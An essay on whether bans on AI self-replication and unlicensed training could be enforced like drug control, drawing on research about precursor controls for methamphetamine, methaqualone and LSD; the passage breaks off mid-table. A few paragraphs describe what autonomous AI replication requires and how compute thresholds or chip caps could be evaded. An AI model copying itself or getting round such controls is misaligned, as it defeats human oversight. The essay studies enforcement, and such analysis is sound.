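# Could Bans on AI Self-Replication and Unlicensed Training Be Enforced Like Drug Control?

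## How drug control works and what an AI ban would forbid

Drug control is the body of law through which states decide who may make, trade and hold substances such as morphine, cocaine and methamphetamine, and punish people who do so without permission. Some legislators and researchers now propose something similar for artificial intelligence (AI), in bills and draft treaties that would forbid training a very powerful AI system without a licence, or forbid AI systems that copy themselves without human approval. Such bans have almost no enforcement history, but drug control is more than a century old, and its record includes some successes, many failures and a fair amount of measurement.

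Three United Nations conventions contain most of the international law on drug control. The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 limits opium, coca, cannabis and related drugs to medical and scientific use. The Convention on Psychotropic Substances of 1971 extends licensing and trade controls to other drugs, including stimulants and hallucinogens. The 1988 convention against illicit traffic commits states to cooperate against traffickers and monitor trade in chemicals used to make drugs. In the United States, the Controlled Substances Act of 1970 lists controlled drugs, requires those who handle them lawfully to register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), and makes handling them outside that system a crime.

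### Lists, licences and ingredients

Drug control begins with scheduling, or placing a substance on a legal list that determines who may make, hold or sell it. The 1961 convention has four lists, and governments can add to them without renegotiating the treaty. According to Boister's *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs*, a World Health Organization committee recommends a change and the UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs decides whether to make it. By January 2023, the lists under the three UN drug conventions held 141 narcotic drugs, 167 psychotropic substances and 33 chemicals used to make drugs, according to the WTO.

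American law sorts controlled drugs into five schedules. Schedule I, the strictest, is for drugs with no accepted medical use, and people may lawfully handle them only in federally approved research. Cocaine and fentanyl are in Schedule II because doctors use them. The Congressional Research Service's *The Controlled Substances Act (CSA)* (2025) notes that an ordinary DEA scheduling decision can take years, and that the agency cannot schedule a drug if the Food and Drug Administration recommends against it. A chemist can also alter a molecule to produce a drug that isn't on any schedule. Congress has tried to close that gap with a rule on analogues, which treats an unapproved substance as a Schedule I drug if it closely resembles a Schedule I or II drug in structure or effect and its maker intends people to consume it.

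The schedules matter because the drugs on them may move only through a closed distribution system, in which registered parties keep records of each transfer. Under the 1961 convention, every government estimates each year how much of a drug its doctors and scientists will need, and the country's production and imports must stay within that estimate. A country may export a shipment only after the destination country has issued an import certificate. Where farmers grow opium poppies lawfully, a national agency licenses them and takes the entire crop.

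This paperwork exists to prevent diversion, the movement of lawfully made goods into unlawful hands. The International Narcotics Control Board, the thirteen-member body that monitors the treaties, thinks it works. According to the UN Information Service's *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people* (2026), a press release on the Board's annual report, diversion of lawfully made controlled substances is "very low", and for psychotropic substances it "has virtually stopped". But the Board is assessing its own system, and according to the same release, trafficking in pharmaceutical opioids is the main drug concern in Africa. A closed system also can't do much about heroin or cocaine made outside licensed firms.

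The treaties also leave enforcement to national governments. One draft of the 1961 convention would have let an international body revise a state's estimates without its consent, and another would have confined opium exports to seven named countries and allowed a mandatory embargo on violators. States removed these provisions, largely on grounds of sovereignty. According to Boister, this left the Board able to demand explanations, declare publicly that a state has broken its obligations and recommend an embargo. The Board does have one fairly strong power. If a government submits no estimate, the Board can set the figure itself, even for a state that never joined the treaty.

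To control drugs made in clandestine laboratories, states restrict the chemicals used to make them. A precursor is a chemical that becomes part of the finished drug, as ephedrine does in methamphetamine. An essential chemical, such as the potassium permanganate used to make cocaine, is a reagent or solvent that the process needs but that does not become part of the drug. US law instead sorts chemicals by their importance to illegal production, so List I includes both ephedrine and iodine, a reagent, while List II includes common solvents and acids such as acetone and hydrochloric acid.

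Internationally, the main tool is a notice before export. The exporting government enters a planned shipment in an online system, and the importing government can check whether the buyer is genuine before the cargo leaves. The system has registered users in 170 countries and territories and handles 30,000 to 35,000 notices a year, according to INCB's *Precursor and chemical trends in illicit drug manufacturing* (2025). In March 2025 authorities used it to stop three tons of a fentanyl precursor. Mishra's *UN drug alert stops shipment* (2026) reports an estimate that this was enough for 700 million to 1.6 billion doses. Governments had added the chemical to the 1988 convention's lists only in December 2024, one of 18 they added that year (INCB, 2025). The lists now include several "designer precursors", which are chemicals with no known legitimate use that manufacturers turn to when the usual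 ingredient comes under control.

*Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, a 2025 review by Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, covers 26 quantitative studies of 37 interventions to control drug ingredients. The reviewers judged 14 interventions effective and 23 ineffective. The effects of the successful ones lasted from a few months to seven years. In one case the drug's price doubled, and in another its purity fell by 40 percent. The others failed because they covered chemicals that producers were not using, because they hit only small-scale operations, or because suppliers found new sources or routes. These counts should not be read as a general success rate, because 20 of the studies concern the United States, 23 concern methamphetamine, and in seven the reviewers saw a high risk that some other event influenced the result.

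### What enforcement does to prices

The standard account of how enforcement affects an illegal market comes from "Risks and Prices", a 1986 essay by Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman. Profit-seeking drug sellers charge more to make up for the risks of prison, seizures and violence from other criminals, much as deep-sea divers earn more than builders on dry land. On this view, enforcement works mainly by making drugs more expensive, and seldom by ending the supply.

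Caulkins and Reuter (2010), in *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices*, liken drug enforcement to a tax. If police consistently seize a third of all drugs, traffickers ship 1.5 kilograms for each kilogram that users consume, and users pay for the lost half-kilogram. In their breakdown of the cost of cocaine in 1990, the wholesale price in Colombia made up 1 percent, compensation for the risk of prison 24 percent, and compensation for physical danger 33 percent. A courier company would carry a kilogram of legal goods from Bogotá to Miami for less than $50, while the price of a kilogram of cocaine rose by about $13,500 over the same journey.

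Higher prices reduce consumption by an amount that depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the quantity people buy when the price rises by 1 percent. Suppose the elasticity is −0.5 and enforcement doubles the price. If the elasticity stays constant as the price rises, the effect compounds, and the quantity is multiplied by 2 to the power −0.5, or about 0.71. Consumption falls by about 29 percent, but sellers collect twice the price on what they still sell, so their total revenue rises by about 41 percent. Estimates for real drugs vary a good deal, so −0.5 is only an illustration. But whenever demand is this unresponsive to price, enforcement that raises prices also raises the total revenue of the sellers who remain in the illegal market.

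Caulkins and Reuter think it plausible that an American cocaine seller in 2005 ran more than five times the risk of incarceration that a seller ran in 1985, yet the price of cocaine was only a quarter as high. This is awkward for the 1986 theory, which they keep as a description of the long run. They conclude more narrowly that illegality plus a modest level of enforcement holds prices far above legal-market levels, and that tougher enforcement adds little. Pollack and Reuter (2014), in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, reach much the same view, though they stress that the available studies are few and weak. Caulkins and Reuter also suspect that enforcement is better at preventing a mass market from forming than at shrinking an existing one, but they concede that this is difficult to test because nobody can easily count the markets that never appeared. If they are right,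 a ban on some AI activity would have its best chance of working before the activity became common.

Controls on raw materials probably do little to raise retail drug prices. Drug prices in source countries make up only 1 to 2 percent of retail prices in rich countries, so even a fivefold rise at the source may barely change what users pay. A chemical that is a still smaller part of the cost could become very expensive without users noticing. Ingredient controls therefore have to work mostly by interrupting production. *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* (Giommoni, 2024) describes how manufacturers can respond once a rule takes effect. They can quit, find another chemical or method of synthesis, or obtain the old chemical by smuggling or theft. Output probably drops until a replacement method runs well, so the effect of a control depends on how long that takes.

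### Two different AI offences

The AI models these proposals cover are programs whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, computers set the weights by running the model on enormous amounts of data and repeatedly adjusting them slightly until the results improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or prohibition applies.

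Specialised chips do the arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 is a common yardstick, and analysts measure a mixed stock of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same capacity. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training, and a well-run project might get 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations, a figure that lawmakers have used as a threshold, would take 10,000 H100s roughly nine or ten months. The chips alone would draw about seven megawatts.

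Training without a licence would therefore be a large industrial operation carried out by people. They would have to buy or rent thousands of chips, find a building and a power supply for them, and hire engineers who can keep the run going. Each of these steps involves outsiders who could notice. The weak point is algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of training compute yields. If better methods produced the same model with a tenth of the compute, 1,000 chips could do the work of 10,000 in the same time, and a threshold of 10^26 operations would no longer cover it. The nearest equivalent in drug control is a new synthesis route that avoids the listed chemical.

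In autonomous replication, an AI system sets up a working copy of itself, or of another model, on another machine without human help. It needs access to a set of weights, a machine with enough memory to run them, a way into that machine, and the skill to install and start the software. It does not need to train anything. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, is a 140-gigabyte file, which fits in the combined memory of two H100s. The largest models need considerably more hardware, but far less than a training cluster. If the model is open-weight, anyone may download its weights, so the system does not have to steal them.

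The risks-and-prices account assumes a seller who fears prison and wants payment for the risk. That describes a company director considering an illegal training run reasonably well, but it doesn't describe self-replicating software. A ban on replication would have to apply to people connected to the software, such as the developer who released it, the firm that rents out the machines, and whoever was supposed to keep the weights secure. Some of them may not have known that a copy existed.

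The word "precursor" can apply to AI if it means an input that the forbidden activity requires. For training, advanced chips are the obvious candidate. For replication, the inputs are weights and a machine to run them on. These AI inputs, unlike drug precursors, can be reused. A methamphetamine cook uses up the ephedrine and must get more, which gives the authorities another chance to intervene. A smuggled chip can be used in one training run after another until it wears out, and copying a file of weights leaves the original intact.

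### Five questions for each case

The same questions apply to a drug ingredient, a chip or a set of weights:

- How many suppliers are there? A chokepoint is a stage of supply with so few suppliers and substitutes that controlling it controls what follows. Inspectors can visit a handful of factories. They have had much less success with coca and opium, where, as Caulkins and Reuter observe, other farmers take up the slack when one country cuts production.
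- What substitutes exist? Enforcement often causes displacement, the shift of a forbidden activity to another place, supplier, method or product. A control can succeed completely against the ingredient it names and still do nothing to the supply of the drug.
- How visible is a violation? A data centre needs a building and a grid connection. A file in transit looks much like other internet traffic.
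- Who gains from evasion, and how much? In the elasticity example, sellers as a group took in more money after the crackdown. With AI the beneficiary might be a state, which would then have little reason to police itself, and the drug treaties offer only weak remedies against an unwilling government.
- How much leakage can the rule bear? Leakage is the quantity of a controlled good that reaches forbidden users despite the controls. A health ministry can count a 29 percent fall in drug use as a real gain, because each dose not taken does some good by itself. A rule meant to slow the spread of powerful AI could also tolerate some evasion. A rule meant to ensure that nobody ever builds a particular kind of system could fail with a single illegal training run, and a ban on replication could fail with a single copy that goes on to make others.

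## Methamphetamine: ingredient controls and the move to Mexico

Methamphetamine is a stimulant whose effects resemble those of cocaine but last much longer. It is fairly simple, though dangerous, to make. For years American producers usually made it from ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are much harder to produce and which drug companies put in cold and sinus medicines. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) explain in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* that both chemicals come from a complex, large-scale industrial process and that production is concentrated. Regulators therefore had good reason to think they had found a chokepoint, and from 1988 Congress passed a series of laws to exploit it.

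### Each control and the way around it

The first law, in force from 1989, made wholesalers keep records of their sales of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine in bulk powder form. It did not cover tablets of the same chemicals, so methamphetamine producers bought those instead. A 1993 act, which took effect in 1995, controlled ephedrine tablets and gave the DEA more oversight of suppliers. Producers then switched to pseudoephedrine. A further act extended the rules in 1996 to products that combine ephedrine with other medicines, and in 1997 to pseudoephedrine products. It applied to sales above 24 grams and exempted blister packs, the foil-backed sheets in which shops sell most cold tablets. Congress lowered the threshold to 9 grams in 2000 but kept the exemption. By then many small American laboratories were making methamphetamine from ordinary cold medicine.

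Giommoni and colleagues, whose review of ingredient controls covers each of these steps, collect the following estimates of what happened after each one.

| In force | What came under control | Methamphetamine-related hospital admissions, California | Purity of methamphetamine, United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Bulk ephedrine and pseudoephedrine powder | −35% | −17 percentage points |
| 1995 | Ephedrine tablets | −48% | −68 points |
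| 1996 | Ephedrine combination products | No change found | No change found |
| 1997 | Pseudoephedrine products | −53% | −29 points |
| 2000 | Smaller purchases | No estimate | No change in one study, +9 points in another |

The steps that worked removed an ingredient that large producers were using at the time. The 1996 step probably failed because large producers had little use for combination products. That step also coincided with a 40 percent rise in the number of California patients who smoked the drug, which had long been associated with Mexican methamphetamine. The study that estimated this rise interprets it as a sign that Mexican supply was already growing, about ten years before Mexico came to dominate the market.

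None of the gains was permanent, though some lasted years. Purity began to recover three years after the 1989 law, and within five years it had passed 80 percent of its earlier level. Hospital admissions started climbing again six months after the 1995 law. They also rose again a year after the 1997 law, but eight years later they were still below their earlier level.

### The 1995 shortage

The largest disruption came in mid-1995, when the US government shut down suppliers that were diverting chemicals to methamphetamine producers. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) compared California before and after the closures, using data on prices, purity, hospital and treatment admissions, arrestees' drug tests, and arrests.

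The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90 percent to 20 percent. Hospital admissions involving amphetamines fell by 50 percent, treatment admissions by 35 percent, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55 percent. Felony methamphetamine arrests halved, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. This is surprising if the drug causes as much crime as police forces commonly say.

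The price returned to its original level within four months. Purity, admissions and arrests took longer, approaching their old levels within eighteen months. Judging the closures by price alone would therefore understate how long their effects lasted, which appears to be closer to a year and a half based on hospital records.

A before-and-after comparison can mislead if something else changed at the same time. Hospital admissions for marijuana, heroin and cocaine did not change in 1995, so a general change in drug use or hospital practice is an unlikely explanation. It is harder to tell which government action was responsible, because the controls on ephedrine tablets took effect in the same year as the closures. Giommoni and colleagues count the two as separate successes, but the falls in purity that researchers attribute to them, 68 and 70 percentage points, are so similar that both studies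 are probably measuring the same shortage.

Even so, this is about the strongest evidence there is for ingredient control. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg think the shortages of the mid-1990s, along with an Australian heroin shortage, were probably the largest and most abrupt reductions in drug supply that any developed country had seen in forty years. They also doubt that such cases help much in predicting the effects of ordinary enforcement, which usually removes far less of the supply.

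### Cold medicine behind the counter

Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states turned to a more ordinary kind of enforcement, restricting sales of cold medicines containing ephedrine or pseudoephedrine. All limited how much a customer could buy and made shops keep the packets behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. Most required buyers to show identification, and 24 made shops keep a logbook to stop people getting round the limit with repeat visits. Federal law applied similar rules nationwide during 2006.

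Because states acted at different times, Dobkin and colleagues could use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a state after its law took effect with the change over the same months in states that had not yet acted. Nationwide shifts in the drug market cancel out because they affect both groups. The method can still give a wrong answer if states passed their laws just as their own drug problems were starting to ease, so Dobkin and colleagues also allowed each state to follow its own trend. This design is stronger than that of the 1995 study, which relied on a single event.

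They estimate that the laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36 percent, judging by those that police seized or discovered. The smallest laboratories declined most, so domestic production fell by less, about 25 percent. But they found no evidence that the quality-adjusted price rose. They also found no significant change in drug arrests or in consumption, which they tracked through drug tests at workplaces and in hospitals. The workplace data stop in April 2006, less than a year after the last states acted, but the hospital data run to the end of 2007 and also show no significant change.

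Part of the explanation is that home laboratories never supplied most of the market. *The Relationship between State Methamphetamine Precursor Laws and Trends* (McBride, Terry-McElrath and colleagues, 2008) cites an estimate that small laboratories, those making a pound or less at a time, supplied about 20 percent of American methamphetamine in 2006. Their share must have been larger before the laws, since police seized 10,015 of them in 2004 and only about 2,159 in 2006. The rest came from "super labs" in the United States, Mexico and Southeast Asia, which could make at least ten pounds in a batch and did not buy their ingredients at pharmacies.

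Results from individual states are similar. In 2010, Mississippi made pseudoephedrine available only on prescription, a stricter rule than most states had. Laboratory seizures there fell by 50 to 77 percent, depending on the study, but the price of methamphetamine did not change. In Oklahoma, positive drug tests in emergency departments rose by 14 to 19 percent after the state's 2004 law.

The retail laws were useful against home laboratories, which catch fire, poison the children who live with them, and contaminate soil and groundwater. McBride and colleagues also describe the risk to police and firefighters who enter these laboratories. Dobkin and colleagues therefore count the fall in domestic production as a policy success in itself. But the laws seem to have done little or nothing to reduce the amount of methamphetamine that Americans used.

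### Measuring the switch to imports

If domestic production fell by a quarter and consumption stayed the same, other sources must have replaced the lost supply. In *Import substitution in illicit methamphetamine markets*, Freylejer and Orr (2023) tried to measure how much imports from Mexico had offset the effect of the 2004–2006 laws.

They first compared regions and found that laboratory seizures fell most in the middle of the United States. A law that only made cold medicine harder to get should have had roughly the same effect everywhere. They therefore take the uneven decline as evidence that Mexican supply replaced local supply, more easily in some regions than in others.

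Freylejer and Orr built an economic model of methamphetamine production and fitted it to data on laboratory seizures and prices. In the model, the laws raised the cost of producing methamphetamine in the United States by 114 to 190 percent. They then compared the estimated change in prices with the change the model predicts if buyers had been unable to switch to imports, and found that switching offset 62 to 83 percent of the increase. At that rate, laws that would have doubled the price without imports would have raised it by only 17 to 38 percent with them.

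In the same model, the import share of the market rose from around 60 percent before the laws to between 75 and 85 percent afterwards in the areas closest to the Mexican border, and from 40 percent to between 60 and 75 percent in the areas farthest from it.

The finding depends on an estimate of what would have happened if the same laws had passed and Mexican suppliers had not responded, which nobody could observe. It also implies that prices still rose somewhat, whereas Dobkin and colleagues detected no increase. The price data are probably too poor to settle the difference. They come from purchases by law enforcement officers, which are not a representative sample of the market, and economists have criticised them for years. But the two studies, using different methods, agree that the laws did real damage to American producers and that most of the benefit went to their competitors in Mexico.

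Other countries have had similar experiences. After the Czech Republic tightened its rules on pseudoephedrine medicines in 2009, traffickers bought the medicines in neighbouring countries with looser rules, and neither arrests nor hospital cases fell. In Queensland, Australia, pharmacies adopted an electronic system for recording sales. Researchers found that it had little effect on production and cited imported methamphetamine as one of the reasons.

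Canada's results are harder to explain. The country introduced controls on producers, distributors and buyers of methamphetamine ingredients in three stages in 2003 and 2004. The purity of methamphetamine in the United States rose by 16 and 14 points after the first two stages, then fell by 14 points after the third. Hospital admissions in Canada rose by about 20 percent after each of the last two stages. Giommoni and colleagues suggest that Mexican producers filled the gap with a purer product. That could explain the purity figures, but it is less clear why a change of supplier would increase hospital admissions in Canada. Methamphetamine use may have been growing anyway.

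### Mexico's ban and the change of method

Mexico was by this time the main source of American methamphetamine, so controls there might reach the large producers that American retail laws missed. The Mexican government began restricting pseudoephedrine imports in 2005 and closed a pharmaceutical company that was supplying the illegal trade in 2007. In 2008 Mexico became the first country in North America to ban imports of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine. *Drug control efforts in Mexico reduce methamphetamine treatment admissions in Mexico* (Medical Xpress, 2010) reports that researchers credited the 2005 controls with a 12 percent drop in voluntary treatment admissions in Mexico.

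Closing the company had a much larger effect. Treatment admissions fell by 56 percent in Mexico and by 48 percent in Texas. After the 2008 ban, which was far broader on paper, admissions fell a further 15 percent in Mexico, with no detectable change in the United States. This comparison may understate how effective such a ban can be, since supply was already short when it took effect. Still, the largest effects in both countries followed the closure of particular businesses that supplied the trade in bulk.

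The shortage ended fairly quickly. The US Department of Justice's *Drug Availability in the United States* records that methamphetamine prices peaked in 2007, then fell through 2008 and 2009 while purity rose. By late 2008 Mexican traffickers had found several ways around the controls. They smuggled ephedrine and pseudoephedrine from China and India through Central Africa, Europe and South America, often under false labels. They imported related chemicals that Mexico did not regulate. They also increasingly made the drug from phenyl-2-propanone (P2P), a method that requires neither ephedrine nor pseudoephedrine.

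Home laboratories in the United States also came back. With less methamphetamine arriving from Mexico in 2007 and 2008, American users and dealers began to make more of their own, and they kept going after Mexican production recovered. Police seized more laboratories in 2009 than in 2008. The retail limits were in force throughout, but groups got round them by "smurfing", sending many people to many shops, each to buy no more than the legal amount. By the end of 2009, 26 states had passed laws to track purchases.

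However, a study in the review by Giommoni and colleagues found that the share of Americans who had used methamphetamine in the past year fell by 35 percent after the company closure, and that the effect had not entirely disappeared by 2014. This is hard to reconcile with prices that were falling by 2008. Occasional users may have given up the drug for good while heavy users, whom household surveys tend to miss, went on as before. Alternatively, the survey may be wrong, as Dobkin and colleagues regard its estimates as noisy and probably too low.

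The move to P2P also affects how to interpret some of the other results. Methamphetamine molecules come in two mirror-image forms, of which d-methamphetamine is much the stronger. Ephedrine and pseudoephedrine yield the strong form. In *Mexico's precursor chemical controls*, Cunningham, Maxwell and colleagues examined whether Mexico's restrictions had brought less potent types, associated with P2P, onto the American market. They found that the proportion of American samples containing d-methamphetamine fell by 62 percent after the first Mexican controls in 2005. The review counts this as a reduction in supply, but the proportion could also have fallen because producers switched methods while selling as much as before.

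For a while, then, the controls may at least have forced producers to sell a worse drug, but that effect has since disappeared. According to DEA's *CY 2023 Annual Methamphetamine Report* (2024), the potency of samples now matches their purity, which suggests that producers have removed virtually all of the weaker form.

### What separates the successes from the failures

Giommoni and colleagues counted 14 successes among 37 interventions. Controls on wholesale trade were effective more often (five of ten) than controls on retail sales (seven of 25), and both company closures were effective.

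Even the retail figure probably overstates how well the controls worked, because several of the successes it counts, including those in Mississippi and Oregon, were declines in the number of laboratories that police seized. The reviewers conclude that retail controls in North America disrupted small producers but had no broader effect on price or purity.

Their three explanations for failure are easier to understand against this history:

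- Some rules covered a chemical that producers were not using, as with the combination products of 1996.
- Others reached only small operations. This is their explanation for the federal laws of 2000 and 2006, neither of which reduced laboratory seizures.
- In the remaining cases, suppliers found another source or route, as they did in the Czech Republic and Mexico.

A legislator could avoid the first mistake with better intelligence, and the second by regulating wholesalers. The third is harder to avoid because it can follow a well-designed control that worked at first. The reviewers found that the effects of methamphetamine controls typically lasted between four months and two years, which they attribute to how easily producers can change ingredients or move. They report longer effects for heroin and cocaine.

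The quality of the evidence is uneven. Of the 26 studies, 24 are interrupted time series, which compare the months after a law with the trend before it. A study could qualify with as few as three observations on each side. The reviewers thought the overall risk of bias was reasonably low, except in seven studies that other events may have distorted. Such events are common in this field, as the overlap in 1995 shows. Many of the studies also come from one group of researchers. Giommoni devoted a separate paper to twelve studies led by James Cunningham, which account for most of the large effects in the review. The main exception is the work of Dobkin and Nicosia, who independently found a similar collapse in 1995.

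None of the studies closely examines how strictly the authorities enforced the rules, so we can't tell whether a control failed because it was a bad idea or because it was poorly enforced. The most recent intervention in the review dates from 2010, before the chemicals that traffickers use to get around the lists of controlled chemicals became a large part of the trade.

### The market today

Almost all methamphetamine in the United States now comes from Mexico. In announcing its 2024 threat assessment, DEA (2024) reported 60 seizures of American methamphetamine laboratories in 2023, down from 23,700 in 2004. (The 2004 figure is more than double the one given by McBride and colleagues, who count only small laboratories. The DEA's figure may also include dump sites and abandoned equipment.) Judged only by the number of laboratories in the United States, the controls would look like a great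 success.

DEA's *CY 2024 Annual Methamphetamine Report* (2025) gives an average purity of 95.2 percent for crystal methamphetamine, up from 93.7 percent in 2020. Of the 486 samples DEA chemists examined in detail, 97.9 percent were made from P2P. The agency warns that these samples may not represent the whole supply, but only a very large error would change the overall picture. Brookings (2024) describes today's methamphetamine as cheaper and more potent than that of the early 1990s.

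There are some signs of decline. The DEA's *2025 National Drug Threat Assessment* reports that the agency's own methamphetamine seizures fell by 27 percent between 2023 and 2024. Deaths involving methamphetamine and similar stimulants reached 36,251 in 2023, and provisional figures for the year to October 2024 are about 21 percent lower than for the year before. Ingredient controls are probably not the reason, because deaths involving cocaine and heroin fell by even more over the same period. Purity has also remained stable, whereas it fell during the shortages of the 1990s. *Methamphetamine supply in North America*, part of the UN drug office's World Drug Report 2026, attributes the stable purity partly to a technique that lets Mexican laboratories recycle their waste into more of the drug, which also increases how much they can make from each shipment of chemicals.

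Authorities have meanwhile tried to control P2P and the chemicals used to make it (pre-precursors). UNODC's *Methamphetamine precursors and laboratories*, also from the 2026 report, describes growing reliance on P2P chemicals between 2014 and 2021. After some of them came under international control, traffickers in some countries seem to have gone back to ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which made up about two thirds of all methamphetamine ingredients seized worldwide in 2024. P2P chemicals still predominate in Mexico. Producers who know both methods can return to the older one whenever the newer becomes difficult, so governments have to control both sets of chemicals at once.

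Over the decade to 2024, the amount of methamphetamine that authorities seized worldwide tripled, while the quantity of ingredients they intercepted fell by 85 percent and the number of laboratories they dismantled fell by 94 percent. The laboratory figure fell partly because countries have narrowed what they count as a laboratory. UNODC attributes the rest of that fall to larger operations and to relocation to countries with weaker controls.

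The chemicals are hard to track even with good trade data. NSDPI's *Structural Shifts in Narcotic Precursor Trade to Mexico*, a University of Virginia study of shipments between January 2020 and April 2026, found that some apparent transit hubs were only places where companies had registered. The goods never passed through them, so inspectors there would not have found any shipments.

For AI, the lesson is that controlling retail sales, or controlling supply in only one country, moves production more than it reduces it. A cap on the chips or rented computing each customer could buy would resemble the limit on cold medicine, and a determined developer could get round it in much the same way, by buying through many customers. If only one country required a licence, the developer could train the model in another. The retail laws did rid many American neighbourhoods of toxic home laboratories,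 even though the drug kept coming. But a country that drove a dangerous training run abroad might gain nothing if the finished model could do harm from anywhere.

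## Methaqualone, LSD and cocaine chemicals: controls reported to have lasted

DEA officials targeted the ingredients of methamphetamine in an attempt to repeat their success with methaqualone, a sleeping pill sold in the United States as Quaalude. A few years earlier, they had helped drive it almost entirely out of the country. People who think supply control can work often cite that case, along with a collapse in LSD supply after two arrests in 2000 and a 2006 rule on a chemical used to make cocaine. Use of the drug fell sharply in all three cases, but it is less certain how much of the fall the controls caused, especially for cocaine.

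### Methaqualone: closing the factories

American doctors began prescribing methaqualone in the mid-1960s as a supposedly non-addictive alternative to barbiturates. By the late 1970s teenagers were taking it with alcohol. Frontline's *the quaalude lesson* reports that in 1981 the DEA ranked methaqualone abuse second only to marijuana abuse, and estimated that 80 to 90 percent of world production went to the illegal trade. Some pills came from "stress clinics", where a licensed doctor wrote prescriptions for about $100 each in cash. Colombian traffickers made counterfeits with powder imported from lawful factories in West Germany, Austria, Hungary and China.

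Gene Haislip, the DEA's third-ranking official, decided to ask those countries to stop. The online magazine Domino Theory bases its account largely on his unpublished memoir, so it is mostly his own version of events. In August 1980 Haislip flew to Barranquilla, a Colombian port, and asked customs officials for a documented seizure he could use as evidence. About a month later they seized four metric tons of methaqualone, which a Hamburg broker had bought from a Hungarian state company. A second seizure, of more than 750 kilograms, came from China.

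Hungary did not use the drug itself, and within days of Haislip's arrival in January 1981 its officials told him they would end production. China took much longer. Its annual output had risen from 4 metric tons in 1979 to 36 in 1980, all for export, and a long exchange of diplomatic cables achieved nothing. In March 1982 Haislip described China's role, which was then classified, in a memo to the DEA's press officer. Within weeks the memo reached the office of Jack Anderson, a well-known investigative columnist. News coverage followed, and on 18 October China announced export restrictions.

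Haislip reports that deaths and injuries from the drug were falling steeply by the beginning of 1983. That is less than three months after the Chinese announcement, which seems too soon for the restrictions alone to explain the drop, since traffickers would have had powder and pills in stock. But supply had been shrinking for some time. Hungary had already withdrawn. According to the drug-history blog Points, the DEA cut the American production quota to zero in 1981, when the last domestic manufacturer stopped making the drug. That same year, the DEA and the Coast Guard began Operation Grouper against 14 groups smuggling in marijuana and millions of doses of methaqualone (DEA 2021). Doctors were also turning to other sleeping pills because of methaqualone's reputation. President Reagan did not sign the law that ended legal sales until 1984, too late for it to explain the decline.

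We therefore cannot tell how much the diplomacy contributed to the first drop. The drug's long absence afterwards is better evidence of its effect, because arrests and seizures rarely keep a popular drug off the market for decades when suppliers can still get the raw material. Small-scale production did reappear. NBC Bay Area's *Emeryville Lab Busted in Quaalude Cartel Case* describes a later California ring that charged up to $35 a pill, but investigators found only three kilograms, or about 6,000 doses, at the laboratory.

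Methaqualone use continued in South Africa, where people crush tablets known as Mandrax and smoke them with cannabis. Illegal laboratories there and in India replaced the legal factories, so the chemistry was not an absolute barrier, even though methaqualone is harder to synthesise than methamphetamine. The difference between South Africa and the United States was most likely demand. South Africa had enough committed users to make illegal production worthwhile, while Americans who wanted a sedative could easily turn to other pills or alcohol.

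### LSD after the Kansas arrests

In November 2000 police in Kansas arrested William Leonard Pickard and Clyde Apperson, who were moving an LSD laboratory away from a former missile silo near Wamego. Slate collected figures on LSD use before and after the arrests. The share of high-school seniors who told a national survey they had used LSD in the past year was 6.6 percent in both 2000 and 2001, 3.5 percent in 2002 and 1.9 percent in 2003. Emergency departments in 21 cities had recorded about 2,500 mentions of the drug every six months since 1995. The count dropped below 1,000 in the second half of 2001 and below 500 in the next six months.

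The delay of several months is consistent with dealers selling off their stock. Users also reported that the price rose from about $5 a dose to as much as $20. If Americans had simply lost interest in LSD, the price should have fallen. The students surveyed had not come to see the drug as more dangerous, and their use of other hallucinogens held steady.

Another possible explanation is that buyers lost places to meet dealers, which could make LSD both scarcer and more expensive. Much of the trade took place at concerts by the Grateful Dead, who stopped touring in 1995, and later by Phish, who stopped at the end of 2000. LSD use among seniors peaked at 8.8 percent in the spring of 1996 and eventually fell to 1.9 percent, with about a third of that fall coming before the arrests. Phish's break is harder to rule out as a cause because it came within weeks of the arrests.

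Most specialists still credit the arrests. In Gizmodo's *There Really Is an LSD Shortage and Here's Why*, the chemist David Nichols says that LSD almost disappeared from the streets immediately afterwards. The DEA claims that availability fell by 95 percent within two years, a larger drop than those in student use (71 percent) and emergency-room mentions (just over 80 percent). The agency has exaggerated this case before. It originally said that it had seized 91 pounds of LSD, which Slate later called an apparent myth.

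The role of the ingredients is less clear. Chemists usually make LSD from compounds found in ergot, a fungus that grows on rye. One of these, ergotamine, is also a migraine medicine, and the 1988 UN convention controls trade in it. A DEA press release (2003) mentions 14 canisters of a required chemical at the silo, worth more than $1 million. At that price the chemical must have been scarce, but a buyer with enough money could evidently still get it. The Kansas case therefore doesn't directly test ingredient control. More plausibly, scarce ingredients and difficult chemistry had kept large producers so few that losing one mattered.

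The supply of LSD eventually recovered somewhat. The DEA reports that seizures later rose again, and it cites a national survey in which 1.7 million Americans had used LSD in the past year. But it also reports that student use was still below 1 percent in 2024. After more than twenty years, a change in teenage tastes is at least as likely to explain the low rate as the loss of one laboratory.

### Chemicals for heroin and cocaine

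Haislip told PBS that after the methaqualone campaign, DEA agents in South America asked him to do the same for chemicals. The 1989 law that controlled bulk ephedrine also covered acetic anhydride, which turns morphine into heroin, and potassium permanganate, which cocaine producers use to remove impurities. Suppliers had to keep records and give at least 15 days' notice of large imports or exports, and officials could stop a shipment or bar a customer.

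Later rules extended the controls to other chemicals. The estimates below appear in the review by Giommoni and colleagues, and all come from studies by James Cunningham's team.

| In force | Chemical controlled | Drug | US price | US purity | US seizures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Acetic anhydride | Heroin | +93% | −40% | −27% |
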